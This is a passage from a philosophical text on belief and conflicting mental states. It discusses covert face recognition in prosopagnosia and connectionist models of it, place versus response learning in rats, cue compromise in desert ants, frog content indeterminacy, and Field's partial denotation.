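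*Acquired prosopagnosia* reserves the term "prosopagnosia" for a relatively selective deficit in recognizing faces that more general problems of perception, cognition or memory cannot explain. Farah, in *Visual Agnosia* (2004), quotes Pallis's 1955 description of an intelligent man with a remarkable memory who could read and name objects without trouble. He could not tell his doctors apart until they spoke. When his wife, by arrangement, walked past his bed, he showed no sign of knowing her. At his club he asked a steward about a stranger who was staring at him, and learned that he had been looking in a mirror. He said he could see the eyes, nose and mouth clearly, but "they just don't add up".

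The deficit can be specific to human faces. Another patient, WJ, took up sheep farming after the strokes that caused his prosopagnosia. McNeil and Warrington tried to teach him names for photographs of sheep and of people. He learned the sheep's names about as well as other people did, but had trouble learning the names for human faces.

### Responses the patient cannot explain

In 1984 the neuropsychologist Russell Bauer measured a patient's skin conductance while showing him faces that the patient could not identify and reading out five names for each. The largest response came with the right name much more often than the one time in five expected by chance. The next year Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio reported that two patients responded more strongly to faces they had once known than to strangers' faces. Their result shows only that something in the patients separates familiar faces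 from unfamiliar ones. Bauer's suggests more, because the response depended on whether the name belonged to the face.

Edward de Haan, Andrew Young and Freda Newcombe (1987) studied PH, who could not name the familiar faces in their tests. But he was faster at deciding whether two photographs showed the same face if he had known the face before his injury. They also gave him an interference task like the one BP, the Capgras patient, later did. His decisions about names were slower when the face shown belonged to someone with a different occupation from the person named, as happens in healthy people, although he was severely impaired at sorting the faces by occupation when asked to.

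In the third task, PH learned names for famous faces. Each face was paired with its real name in one condition and with someone else's in the other, so Robert Redford's face might be paired with "Harrison Ford". He needed fewer trials to learn the real names, even for faces he had failed to identify beforehand. This result is the most specific of the three. A sense of familiarity could speed up the matching task, and information about occupation could produce the interference, but neither would make "Robert Redford" easier to learn than "Harrison Ford" for Redford's face, since both men are famous actors. PH must have retained some trace of the link between particular faces and their names.

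### How complete the loss is

Psychologists usually say these patients have no conscious access to what their responses reveal. The standard check is to show a patient a familiar face beside an unfamiliar one and ask which is familiar. A patient who is only guessing should be right half the time.

Stone and Valentine (2003), in *Viewpoint*, doubt that the patients are only guessing. One patient, FE, scored 10 out of 16 (62.5 per cent), which the researchers who tested him treated as chance. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 23 per cent of the time, so the score is no evidence that FE could recognise anyone, but with only 16 trials it is also weak evidence that he could not. He needed at least 12 correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5 per cent level. If his true rate was 62.5 per cent, the test would detect his ability only about 22 per cent of the time.

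Stone and Valentine therefore combined the scores of ten patients who could identify almost nobody by sight. The scores ranged from 44 to 75 per cent, with a mean of 55.5 and a standard deviation of 8.4. To test whether the mean differs from 50, we divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of patients, which gives the standard error, and then divide the patients' advantage over chance by that:

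8.4 / √10 ≈ 2.66, and (55.5 − 50) / 2.66 ≈ 2.07.

Ten patients who were all guessing would produce a result this high less than 4 per cent of the time. But Stone and Valentine counted only scores above chance as surprising, and if we count equally extreme scores in either direction, the figure rises to about 7 per cent. One patient, NR, also scored 75, and without NR the mean falls to 53.3. Although both points weaken the evidence, it was still premature to conclude that such patients cannot detect familiarity at all when asked directly.

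The wording of the question may matter too. Greve and Bauer showed a patient some unfamiliar faces, then paired each with a new one. He was right 53 per cent of the time when asked which of the two he had seen before, but chose the face he had seen about 70 per cent of the time when asked which he preferred. The earlier exposure had clearly left some trace, which could guide his answers about preference much better than his answers about recognition.

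### A network with a weak connection

Burton, Young and colleagues turned Bruce and Young's model into a working network in *Understanding covert recognition* (1991) and used it to reproduce some of PH's results. In the network, face recognition units connect to person identity nodes, and a person's name can also activate their node through a separate route. The nodes connect to units for facts about people, such as their occupations, and people with a fact in common share a unit. Activation flows both ways, and a person counts as familiar once their node's activation passes a threshold.

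To imitate PH, Burton and colleagues weakened the connections between the face units and the person nodes. Some invented numbers show how this can leave priming intact. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and Groucho Marx's face normally raises his node to 0.8. If damage cuts the strength of the connection to a quarter, the node reaches only 0.2, and the network does not recognise him. If half of that 0.2 still passes to a shared unit for the Marx Brothers, and half of that passes on to Harpo's node, Harpo's node rises to 0.05. The name "Harpo Marx" then appears and raises his node by 0.05 at each step. The node reaches the threshold in nine steps instead of ten, so the network responds to Harpo's name faster because of a face it did not recognise.

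The altered network behaved as PH did on the priming and interference tasks. Activation that stays below the network's threshold explains why PH could not say whose face he saw and why the face still affected his reaction times.

### A network with a damaged store

*Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property* (Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera, 1993) describes a network that represents each face as a pattern of activation across a group of units. No single unit stands for Groucho's face, because the same units help represent many faces, much as the hidden units were shared in the network of sixteen propositions. A second group represents facts about people, and a third represents names. Training adjusted the connection weights until a face produced the right pattern of facts and the right name, and a name produced the right face. Activation passes back and forth between the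 groups until the network settles into a stable pattern.

Farah and colleagues then damaged the part of the network that represents faces. At some levels of damage, the network was poor at naming faces and sorting them by occupation, or did no better than chance. It still relearned the old pairs of faces and names faster than it learned new ones. It also settled faster on familiar faces than on unfamiliar ones, just as PH had matched them faster, and the faces still primed and interfered with its judgements about names.

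These effects survive because a damaged network keeps some of the weights that once produced the right answers. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that four features of Groucho's face each send 0.25 to a unit for his name, and that the unit responds when its total input reaches 0.8. In the intact network, the unit receives 1.0. If damage destroys two of the features, it receives only 0.5, which is too little to produce the name. If each learning trial then adds 0.05 to both surviving connections, the total rises by 0.1 per trial and the name returns after three trials. A new name, whose connections start at zero, would need eight. The damaged network can give neither name at first, but it is much closer to giving the old one.

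In *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations* (1992), Wallace and Farah use healthy people to make a similar point, questioning whether faster relearning shows that face recognition works normally outside awareness. They taught people names for a set of faces and waited six months, by which time the people had forgotten many of the names. Relearning was still easier. Ordinary forgetting presumably weakens a memory rather than hiding an intact one from consciousness, so faster relearning does not require an intact memory.

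### Where the damage is

Farah contrasts this explanation with several in which visual recognition works normally and the problem arises afterwards. De Haan, Bauer and Greve proposed in 1992 that a face-processing module works normally but cannot send its output to a separate system for conscious awareness. Bauer's earlier explanation used the same two routes as Ellis and Young's first account of Capgras, but with the ventral route damaged, so Hirstein and Ramachandran's doubts about the dorsal route apply to it too. Tranel and Damasio thought the visual representation of a face becomes active as usual but cannot activate the patient's knowledge of the person's name or voice. Farah places Burton's network in this group because its face units are intact.

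Stone and Valentine see more in common between the networks. In both, a damaged but not destroyed system can still recognize faces covertly, and the covert tasks detect activation too weak for naming. Neither network has a separate module for awareness. The networks differ in whether the damage weakens the output of an intact store of faces or affects the store itself.

If the store is damaged, patients should also have trouble perceiving faces, and many do. In a survey of 44 published cases, 85 per cent of patients complained that things looked different to them. Others pass tests of matching photographs of unfamiliar faces, but this can be misleading. One of Newcombe's patients did well on such tests by studying details like the hairline for a long time, and his performance dropped markedly when an oval frame hid the hairline. Another patient, LH, matched faces better when they were upside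 down, the reverse of what healthy people do. Farah concludes that his damaged face system was still operating on upright faces and making him worse at the task. But the dispute is about patients who show covert recognition, and a patient with damaged perception might not be one of them.

The patient FE provides a more direct test. Bobes and colleagues recorded his brain's electrical response as he looked at pairs of photographs of unfamiliar people. He did badly at saying whether two photographs with different expressions showed the same person, yet his brain responded differently to matches and mismatches, and did so as quickly as healthy people's brains. This suggests that he perceived the faces normally. However, one early component of his response was unusually large, which suggests that he did not. An earlier study by the same group had concluded that his stored representations of faces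 were impaired. Stone and Valentine point out that he might have been able to hold a face in mind briefly without being able to store it.

Evidence from people whose prosopagnosia began in childhood gives some support to the other side. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Face recognition in developmental prosopagnosia* summarises brain recordings suggesting that famous faces could activate stored visual representations even when participants did not recognise them. The recordings did not show a later response that researchers link to knowledge about the person. This fits a break between seeing the face and knowing the person. But these participants had not lost an ability they once had, and PH's interference effect suggests that some knowledge about people did become active in him.

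Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticises the assumption that the undamaged parts of a mind keep working as before. In a network where activation passes back and forth, damage to the face units also changes what the units for facts and names do. We therefore cannot assume that each preserved response comes from an intact component, or that each lost response had its own component.

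### The exchange of 1999

By 1999 each group had a network that reproduced some of the evidence, but the groups disagreed about how much this proved. In *Simulating face recognition*, Young and Burton tested both networks on findings beyond those their designers had started with. They reported that Farah and colleagues' network could simulate only the data it was built to fit, whereas their own usually did well. They concluded that we can rarely learn much about the underlying processes from a model designed to fit one set of data.

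O'Reilly and Farah responded by simulating several more covert recognition tasks with the same basic model. This weakens the charge that the model fitted only the original results, though it matters how far they had to adjust it for each new task. *Simulation and explanation*, by Burton and Young, then listed three remaining disagreements between the groups, about what a model needs to reproduce, how important distributed representations are, and how to account for *provoked overt recognition*. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* (Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton, 2023) describes this last effect as recognition that sometimes occurs when a patient sees several people from the same category together, such as a group of politicians.

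In Burton's network, this could happen because each politician's face would send a little activation to the shared unit for politicians, which would return some of it to all their nodes and might push a few over the threshold. In a damaged distributed network, the extra context could instead help an incomplete pattern settle into the right one. Either mechanism would let the patient recognise a face that he could not recognise when it was shown alone, so the effect does not show which network is the better model.

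The forced-choice scores are hard to explain with either network. In Burton's network, a decision about familiarity cannot draw on activation below the threshold, which Burton and Young insisted was a defining feature of the model. A patient whose nodes all stay below the threshold should therefore be guessing. Farah and colleagues proposed that familiarity might come from how fast the network settles. But Stone and Valentine note that, at some levels of damage where other covert effects survive, the network settled about equally fast on familiar and unfamiliar faces. If patients really do score slightly above chance, both networks need changes. Whether they do is uncertain, because the average depends so much on a few patients and on the choice of test.

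Andrew Young and Hadyn Ellis suggested that a patient with only moderate prosopagnosia and no covert recognition would seriously challenge both models. Stone and Valentine knew of no such patient in 2003. To show which network was better, we would need a different kind of patient, one with clear covert recognition whose perception of faces was normal on tests that he could not pass by studying single features. The damaged-store account predicts that no patient of this second kind exists.

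### Whether the damaged network knows whose face it is

Before the damage, the network built by Farah and colleagues outputs Groucho's name when it is given his face. It may be too simple to know anything, but suppose it knew whose face this was. Does it still know after the damage?

Faster relearning is not a good reason to attribute knowledge to the damaged network. Wallace and Farah's participants also relearned names faster, and we would ordinarily say that they had forgotten those names. The interference effect is better evidence because it does not depend on new training. The face affects what the network does now, in a way that depends on the person's occupation. But the effect is small and appears only in special tasks, and the network cannot use the same information to sort the faces.

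In Burton's network, the face unit for Groucho is intact and becomes active when his face appears. A representationalist can therefore point to a discrete state with a fairly definite content, but still has to ask whether such a poorly connected state plays the role of a belief. Someone who believes in fragmentation might say that it does, in a small fragment that guides reaction times and little else. The system as a whole would then believe that this is Groucho under Lewis's permissive rule, but not under his stricter one.

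The face unit responds to a face, and the person node connects that face with the person's name and facts about them. Abid, in *Recognition is an Interface Between Perception and Cognition*, argues that recognition is where what we perceive meets what we know. If so, weakening the connection between the unit and the node prevents recognition from being completed, rather than hiding a completed act of recognition from the patient. The active face unit is then more like a representation in early vision, which is not something a person believes.

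The damaged distributed network has no such state. A pattern across the face units may or may not still be closer to Groucho's than to anyone else's. Suppose the pattern for Groucho is 1101, the pattern for Harpo is 1100, and damage removes the last unit. Both faces now produce 110, so the face store no longer distinguishes them. If this pattern slows a judgement about a politician's name, it carries some information, perhaps that the face belongs to an entertainer. But its content is indeterminate, because no fact about the store makes it a representation of Groucho rather than Harpo. This indeterminacy need not affect every face, since damage can leave some patterns distinct, and the relearning advantage depends on links between particular faces and names.

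For a representationalist, the two explanations of PH lead to different conclusions. If an intact face unit is weakly connected to the rest of the system, its content is definite and we have to decide whether it counts as a belief. If the store is damaged, there may be no fact about whom the remaining state represents. We cannot use the reaction times to decide between the explanations, because both networks reproduce them.

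A dispositionalist would say that PH does not believe that this is Robert Redford, whichever network is right. PH does not greet the people he sees, use their names or expect them to know him, and a delay in classifying a printed name is a tiny part of what we expect of someone with that belief. An interpretationist would agree, because ascribing the belief would wrongly predict nearly everything PH does apart from his performance on a few tasks. For both, the mechanism matters mainly for predicting what PH would do in circumstances nobody has tried. Provoked recognition is one example. If seeing several politicians together lets a patient say who they are, a representationalist can add that he had stored the information and only failed to retrieve it, as Ben did with the news about the bridge. But a question about the bridge is enough to remind Ben, while asking a patient with prosopagnosia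 whose face this is does not help him.

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera, in *Neural correlates of perceptual awareness*, ask what the brain needs for conscious perception that it does not need for unconscious perception. On the account their network supports, the answer is largely better information, since the same store that fails at naming can still produce covert effects. Awareness would then arise when the information is good enough to guide speech and action generally. This would also explain why a patient's silence is informative. PH fails to say who he sees only because he cannot work it out, whereas someone like Joe with the gunman might keep a belief to himself.

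Such a patient can still have beliefs about the person in front of him. The man at the club believed that a stranger was staring at him. Suppose that Pallis's patient likewise took the woman passing his bed for a stranger, but his skin responded to her as his wife. His responses would then conflict, but his words and actions would fit the belief that she was a stranger, and the skin response would be a poor reason to say that he also believed she was his wife. Unlike DS, who went on calling the man in front of him an impostor, he would have given up his mistake as soon as she spoke.

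## Rats and ants whose learned guides point different ways

When a patient with prosopagnosia says who he thinks someone is, we usually give his answer more weight than a small change in his skin conductance. A rat can't tell us where it expects to find food, so if only assertion can settle what a creature believes when its responses conflict, a rat with conflicting responses has no determinate belief about the matter. But experimenters can briefly silence part of a rat's brain and watch what it does, which can show whether the rat has stored a second answer that its earlier behaviour did not reveal.

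### What a rat learns in a maze

In the 1940s, followers of two American psychologists disagreed about what a rat learns when it learns to find food in a maze. Clark Hull thought it learns a habit, so that the sight of a junction triggers a left turn. Edward Tolman thought it learns where things are and uses this "cognitive map" to work out where to go. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes the cross-shaped mazes both sides used to test these ideas.

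Suppose a rat always starts from the south arm and always finds food in the west arm. After some practice it turns left at the junction, but we can't tell whether it has learned to turn left or to go west. The researchers then run a *probe trial*, in which they start the rat from the north arm, so that west is on its right. If it goes west, they call it a place learner. If it turns left again, it ends up in the east arm, where it has never found food, and they call it a response learner.

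Early results were mixed. Tolman's rats learned to go to a fixed place faster than they learned to make a fixed turn. His former student Hugh Blodgett tested rats in plain surroundings with a single landmark, and most repeated the turn even after he moved the landmark. In 1957 Frank Restle concluded that rats use whatever cues they have and are not by nature place learners or response learners. They therefore tend to learn places in a room full of visible objects and turns in a bare room.

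### Silencing one system

Mark Packard and James McGaugh (1996) used the probe trial to test whether the two kinds of learning depend on different parts of the brain. They focused on the hippocampus, which helps animals remember places, and the caudate nucleus, which is involved in habits. Packard describes the experiment in *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*. They trained rats for seven days with the same starting arm and the same food arm. Before a probe trial on day 8, they temporarily silenced one of the two regions in some rats by infusing it with the anaesthetic lidocaine. Other rats received an infusion without the drug. The rats then trained for seven more days and had a second probe trial on day 16, again after an infusion. The table shows what most rats in each condition did.

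| Probe trial | No drug | Hippocampus silenced | Caudate nucleus silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 8 | Went to the learned place | No preference | Went to the learned place |
| Day 16 | Made the learned turn | Made the learned turn | Went to the learned place |

The most revealing result came from silencing the caudate nucleus on day 16. By then, most undrugged rats made the learned turn and ended up in the wrong arm. Rats with the same training whose caudate nucleus was silenced with lidocaine went to where they had found food. The drug can't have taught them where that was, so they must have kept the information while the habit controlled their behaviour. Packard describes the place representation as "un-masked".

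Packard and McGaugh reported that rats whose hippocampus was silenced on day 8 had no preference, presumably because the turning habit was still weak. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) describes these rats as using a response strategy early on, which is accurate only if it means that they made the turn more often than undrugged rats did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rats had two stored answers on day 16, but weaker evidence that they had two on day 8.

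Packard later found that he could change whether rats went to the learned place or made the learned turn. After early training sessions, he infused glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, into either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. Rats given it in the hippocampus still went to the learned place on day 16, while rats given it in the caudate nucleus were already making the learned turn on day 8.

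Other experiments suggest that rats store more than one answer. *Place versus response learning revisited* tested place and turn learning separately by rearranging a maze whose arms radiate from a centre, and found that well-trained rats had learned both strongly. Goodman describes rats that kept an old habit after learning a new one. When researchers disrupted a small area at the front of the rats' brains, the rats stopped making a turn they had learned. After the rats had learned a new turn, disrupting the same area again stopped the new turn and brought back the old one.

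The shift from place to turn is less dependable. In *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum Does Not Enduringly Disrupt*, 12 rats were split evenly between the two strategies on day 8 and again on day 16, although 8 of them had switched. In *Reversal Learning and Associative Memory Impairments in a BACHD Rat Model*, normal rats were tested at two and six months old, and 73 per cent of each group already made the learned turn on day 8. But by day 16 about two-thirds of the six-month-old rats went to the learned place, the opposite of the shift that Packard and McGaugh found. Goodman adds that in some studies only male rats shift from place to turn, while females' choices depend on their oestrogen levels. We therefore can't tell from the amount of training alone whether a rat will follow the learned place or the learned turn. But the evidence that it can store both doesn't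 depend on which one controls its behaviour first.

### Whether the turn expresses a belief

An undrugged rat that makes the learned turn on day 16 may still believe that the food is in the west arm. The turn may not be evidence of any belief about where the food is, because a rat can turn left out of habit without thinking that there is food in the east, just as Ben can drive towards the bridge out of habit without thinking that it is open. On this view, the rat has one belief and a habit that sometimes takes it to the wrong place.

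Experiments that make the food less attractive give this view some support. If a rat goes to a place because it believes food is there and wants it, it should stop when it no longer wants the food, whereas a habit should continue. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* describes an experiment in which researchers let rats fill up on the food before the probe trial. According to Geerts and colleagues, this made the rats switch from going to the learned place to making the learned turn. Rats with a damaged hippocampus relied on the turn whether or not they had eaten. Of the two behaviors, therefore, only going to the place depended on wanting the food.

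Most experiments of this kind agree, but Goodman reports one with a mixed result. Extensively trained mice kept running for food after researchers had paired it with nausea, but when they started from the opposite arm, they made the learned turn less often than before. Perhaps a familiar starting point triggers the habit automatically, and the animal's current wants have more influence when it starts somewhere unfamiliar.

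A representationalist can say that the rat on day 16 believes the food is in the west, because it has stored that information and uses it once lidocaine silences the caudate nucleus. The lidocaine result is harder for a dispositionalist to interpret. Joe could talk about his beer as soon as the gunman left, and nothing in Joe had to change. Lidocaine changes the rat, so its behavior under the drug may show only what it would be disposed to do with a different brain. It would help to know what an undrugged rat does in other circumstances, such as whether it takes a short cut to the west arm when one opens.

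Geerts and colleagues built a computer model of how the two systems produce one action. A hippocampal part and a striatal part (the caudate nucleus belongs to the striatum) each estimate how much reward will follow from each action. An arbitrator averages these estimates, giving more weight to the part that has recently made better predictions. Suppose the hippocampal part estimates a reward of 1 for going west and 0 for going east, and the striatal part estimates the reverse. If the hippocampal part has a weight of 0.7, going west is worth 0.7 and going east is worth 0.3, so the simulated rat goes west. With more training, the striatal part predicts better and gains weight. Once its weight passes 0.5, the simulated rat goes east.

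The arbitrator resembles the unit that combined evidence from Ann's face and voice, but Geerts and colleagues also biased it towards the striatal part because that part needs less computation. The simulated rat may therefore turn east because of this bias, not because it has better evidence that the food is there. Even if real rats have such an arbitrator, we can't infer from its choice where they think the food is.

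### Ants that head between two directions

A rat in a maze has to choose one arm, but an ant in open desert can take a direction between those its guides indicate. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (2024) describes *path integration*, in which an animal continually updates a record of its direction and distance from the start of its journey. Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* get direction from the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind, and distance from their strides and the apparent movement of the ground past them. If an ant walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north, its record should put the nest 5 metres away, roughly to the south-west.

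Ants also remember their surroundings and can use these memories to steer home. Atlas of Science's *Multitasking in navigation in desert ants* describes how researchers make the two guides conflict by moving an ant from a feeder before it starts for home. The sky looks the same from the new place, so the path record still gives the direction from the feeder to the nest, while the skyline gives the direction to the nest from the release point.

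Suppose the nest is 10 metres south of the feeder, and a researcher releases the ant 10 metres east of the feeder. The path record points south and the skyline points south-west, 45 degrees away. An ant that heads midway between the two goes 22.5 degrees west of south. By the time it has gone 10 metres south, it has moved about 4 metres west, which leaves it about 6 metres from the nest and 4 metres from the spot the path record leads to.

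Ants do compromise in this way. Matthew Collett (2012) put the path record and visual memories of *Cataglyphis fortis* into conflict by varying amounts and found that the ants took intermediate paths. In *Combining sky and earth* (2014), Legge, Wystrach and colleagues trained Australian desert ants to leave a round arena with an artificial skyline, then rotated the arena. They also moved ants from a feeder to places where the natural skyline and the path record pointed in different directions. In both experiments the ants generally took an intermediate direction, and in the natural setting they gave the skyline more weight where it was more informative.

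When researchers used a mirror to make the sun appear 180 degrees from its real position, Australian desert ants compromised, heading between the direction given by the sun and the one given by their other cues. According to *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience*, desert ants run their navigation strategies in parallel instead of switching between them. However, Freas and Cheng, in *Learning and time-dependent cue choice in the desert ant, Melophorus bagoti*, note that ants on well-known routes may follow the skyline instead of compromising.

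Compromise can be a sensible way to use two imperfect measurements. If the errors in two estimates of a direction are independent, the most accurate average gives each estimate a weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its errors. Suppose the skyline points to 0 degrees and the path record to 60 degrees. If both have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the best estimate is 30 degrees. If the path record's standard deviation is only 10 degrees, it gets four times the weight of the skyline:

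(1 × 0 + 4 × 60) / 5 = 48 degrees.

Wystrach, Mangan and Webb (2015), in *Optimal cue integration in ants*, tested whether ants use such weights by letting them run different distances before facing a conflict. An error in position changes the direction to the nest less when the nest is farther away. If an ant's record puts the nest half a metre too far to one side, the ant will be about 27 degrees off course when the nest is 1 metre away, but only about 6 degrees off at 5 metres. Small errors also accumulate along a path, but the researchers expected a longer record to give a more reliable direction overall. The ants gave longer records more weight, by about the amount that optimal weighting predicted. After a further experiment, however, the researchers suggested that ants may not estimate how certain the record is, and may instead use the distance it gives to the nest as a rough guide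 to its reliability.

### What the compromise means

An ant that heads 30 degrees from each of its guides might believe that home is in that direction, even though neither guide points there. If both guides are slightly inaccurate estimates of the direction of home, their average may be the ant's best estimate. In the same way, it did not matter that neither of the door's recognisers gave the visitor a 0.69 chance of being Ann.

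This interpretation is less plausible when the conflict is large. If each guide has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the difference between them should have a standard deviation of about 14 degrees. A difference of 60 degrees is more than four times that. It is much more likely that one guide is badly wrong than that each is wrong by 30 degrees. For example, a gust of wind could carry the ant away without changing its path record. A good estimator would allow for this possibility and often use only one guide's direction. But Legge and colleagues found that ants compromised even when the directions were very different.

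The ant may therefore be more like a trolley with two people pulling it in different directions. The trolley goes between them, although neither wants it to. The ant doesn't believe that home is in between on the fragmentation view either. If the path record and the visual memory are separate fragments, neither represents home as being there, so neither of Lewis's rules gives the ant that belief.

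*A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects* (2020) suggests how an ant's brain might represent the middle direction. In its model, each guide's direction appears as a bump of activity on a ring of cells, with a wider bump indicating less certainty, and further rings combine the bumps. If real ants have such rings, a representationalist can point to a state that carries the compromise direction and controls the ant's movement. But the state's content might be an instruction to go that way, which the ant could follow without believing that home is that way.

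To tell these possibilities apart, we would need to know what else the state does. If the ant used the compromise direction to correct its path record, or to work out the route from home to a feeder, the state would be acting as information about where home is. If the state affected only the ant's next steps, we would have little reason to call it a belief.

### Whether a creature without language can believe anything

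Some philosophers would reject the question because they think ants have no beliefs. Donald Davidson thought only creatures with language have them. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has gone up a nearby maple. We naturally say the dog thinks the cat is up the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think the cat is up the oldest tree? Davidson argues that a belief about a tree depends on many other beliefs about trees, and that nothing the dog does gives us reason to think it has those.

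Davidson also argues that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief, because it must be able to recognise that it was mistaken. He thinks this requires language. But a rat that finds a maze arm empty can search it again and change its route without thinking about its earlier belief. Davidson could reply that the rat is only reacting to a change. However, his standard is so demanding that it would also seem to deny beliefs to toddlers who look for a hidden toy but don't yet understand that people can be wrong.

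Stich makes a different objection in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979). He accepts that animals have states that work much like beliefs but doubts that we can specify the content of those states. We may say that a dog believes there is a bone in the garden, but the dog does not know that bones are parts of skeletons, and it might be just as happy with a convincing imitation. Stich thinks we can comfortably use our own words to describe a creature's belief only if the creature shares many of our related beliefs.

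This might show only that English has no word for the things a dog treats as bones. The dog's state could still have definite content. Experiments can also rule out some descriptions. Going west and turning left are the same movement in training, but they are different movements in the probe trial. A researcher could then test whether a rat that goes west is relying on one landmark or on the arrangement of several. We can learn from such tests which differences matter to the rat, even if it doesn't have our concept of west.

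Peter Carruthers defends beliefs in ants and bees in *On Being Simple Minded* (2004). He requires only that an animal have separate states representing how things are and what it wants, and that these states guide its actions together because of their contents. Path integration gives him a good example. As *How to Navigate in Different Environments and Situations* explains, ants on featureless saltpans use their path record to return to food as well as to go home. To find the food, they compare the record's current state with a remembered vector from the nest to the food. If the food is 10 metres north of the nest, and the ant is 4 metres north and 3 metres east of it, the ant must go 6 metres north and 3 metres west. The same record can lead the ant in different directions depending on whether it wants food or home, whereas each state of the office door always controls the same action in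 the same way.

Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner argue in *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (2011) that ants can navigate as they do without a unified map. They built an artificial network with a path record and separate landmark memories, which could not use the path record's information in their calculations. The simulated insect still performed tasks that other researchers had taken as evidence for a cognitive map. This does not refute Carruthers, since a belief can combine with a desire without being part of a map. But if real ants work this way, an ant may have no single view of where its nest is.

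The guides of real ants may be less isolated than this. Schwarz, Mangan and colleagues, in *How Ants Use Vision When Homing Backward*, studied ants walking backwards, as they do when they drag heavy food. These ants steered by the sky and could not use their memories of the scene until they turned round to look at it. They then corrected their direction and kept the new course when they walked backwards again. An ant can therefore transfer a direction from visual memory to its sky compass. This transfer is better evidence than an intermediate heading that the ant has one view of the way home, because the ant has used information from one guide to set the other, rather than just steering between them.

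### The frog and the fly

An animal's belief-like state can have indeterminate content even when its guides agree. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in the wild are often flies, but they also snap at moving pellets. The cells that trigger the snap could represent a fly, food, or just something small, dark and moving, since each description fits what normally happens in a pond. The frog has only one response, so the indeterminacy doesn't come from a conflict.

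Some philosophers try to settle the content of such states by their biological function, meaning what the states did that helped past members of the species survive. If a frog's state has the function of helping it catch food, the state could then misrepresent a pellet as food. Jerry Fodor objected that evolution does not distinguish between different descriptions of what the frog snaps at. Ancestral frogs survived by snapping at small, dark, moving things that were also flies and food, so their survival doesn't show which of these the state was for.

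Karen Neander answers in *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995) that the state represents something small, dark and moving. The frog's visual system has the function of responding to such things, so its response to a pellet is correct. A damaged frog that responded the same way to a snail would misrepresent it. This answer fits how scientists explain the frog's vision, but it means that a healthy frog that keeps eating pellets makes no mistake about what it sees.

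David Papineau holds that an animal's belief is true under the conditions in which the actions it prompts will satisfy the animal's desires. This suggests that the frog's state represents food, because snapping at a pellet does the frog no good. But in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* (1998) he accepts that content may be indeterminate in creatures too simple to have separate beliefs and desires. If one state both registers the fly and makes the frog snap, there may be no further fact that settles whether it represents a fly or food.

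Whether an ant's guides contradict each other also depends on what they represent. Suppose an ant has walked 10 metres north from its nest when a researcher carries it east. If its path record represents the nest as 10 metres to the south, the record is now false and conflicts with what the skyline indicates. If the record represents only how far and in which direction the ant has walked, it is still true. The guides would then point the ant in different directions without contradicting each other.

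Neander's approach seems to favour the view that the ant's internal record represents its walking, since the system responds to the ant's movements and the sky, not to the nest. Papineau's approach favours the view that it represents the position of the nest, because the record helps the ant get home or back to food only if the ant is where the record places it in relation to the nest. Because the same record serves both goals, its content is more constrained than that of a state in a frog that only triggers a snap.

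## Taking two things for one and what the confused thought is about

A frog may be so simple that nothing settles whether its state represents a fly or food, but content can also be indeterminate in someone who reasons well and knows what his words mean, if he has taken two things for one. The philosopher Joseph Camp (2002) examines this error in *Confusion*, with the example of a man called Fred who buys an ant colony. As Frost-Arnold and Beebe tell the story in *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language*, the shop owner says that every colony has many small ants but only one big one. Fred decides to call the big ant "Charley", but his colony has two big ants, Ant A and Ant B. Suppose he never sees them together and thinks "There's Charley" whenever either of them appears. When he believes that Charley is big, which ant is his belief about?

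Philip Kitcher and others hold that what a name like "Charley" refers to depends on the occasion of its use. If Fred is watching Ant A when he says "Charley is eating", he is talking about Ant A. This is plausible for what he says while watching, but when he is at work and can't see either ant, he still believes that Charley is big. On this view, Fred is also a worse reasoner than he seems. Suppose that yesterday he saw Ant A eat a grape and Ant B eat a raisin, and that neither ate anything else. He concludes that Charley ate a grape and a raisin. If each "Charley" refers to the ant he was watching, he has gone from two truths to a falsehood by using one word in two senses. But Fred's mistake was thinking there was one ant, not using his words carelessly.

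### True whichever ant he means

Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) offers a way to avoid choosing between the ants. On Field's account, "Charley" *partially denotes* each ant, so both are candidates for what the name stands for. A sentence is true if it is true under every candidate, false if it is false under every candidate, and otherwise indeterminate. For example, if Ant A is in the left chamber and Ant B is in the right, "Charley is in the left chamber" is indeterminate.

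| Sentence | If "Charley" is Ant A | If "Charley" is Ant B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charley is big | True | True | True |
| Charley is in the left chamber | True | False | Indeterminate |
| Charley is in the right chamber | False | True | Indeterminate |
| Charley is in the left or the right chamber | True | True | True |

The last sentence is true even though neither half of it is true. This is different from ordinary ignorance. If Fred had only one big ant and didn't know where it was, one half would be true, but he wouldn't know which.

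A compound sentence with two indeterminate halves can also be indeterminate or false. Suppose that Ant A is eating in the left chamber while Ant B rests in the right. "Charley is in the left chamber or Charley is eating" is true of Ant A and false of Ant B, so it is indeterminate. To evaluate a compound sentence, we have to know which ant each half is true of, not just that each half is indeterminate. Fred concludes that Charley ate a grape and a raisin. "Charley ate a grape" and "Charley ate a raisin" are each indeterminate, but Fred's conclusion is false because neither ant ate both.

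Field's rule therefore lets us say that nothing settles which ant Fred's belief is about, and also that much of what he believes is true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Field's claim as less sweeping than arguments that reference is indeterminate in general. The reference of "Charley" is indeterminate because of a particular fact about the colony, and Fred's other words can still have determinate reference.

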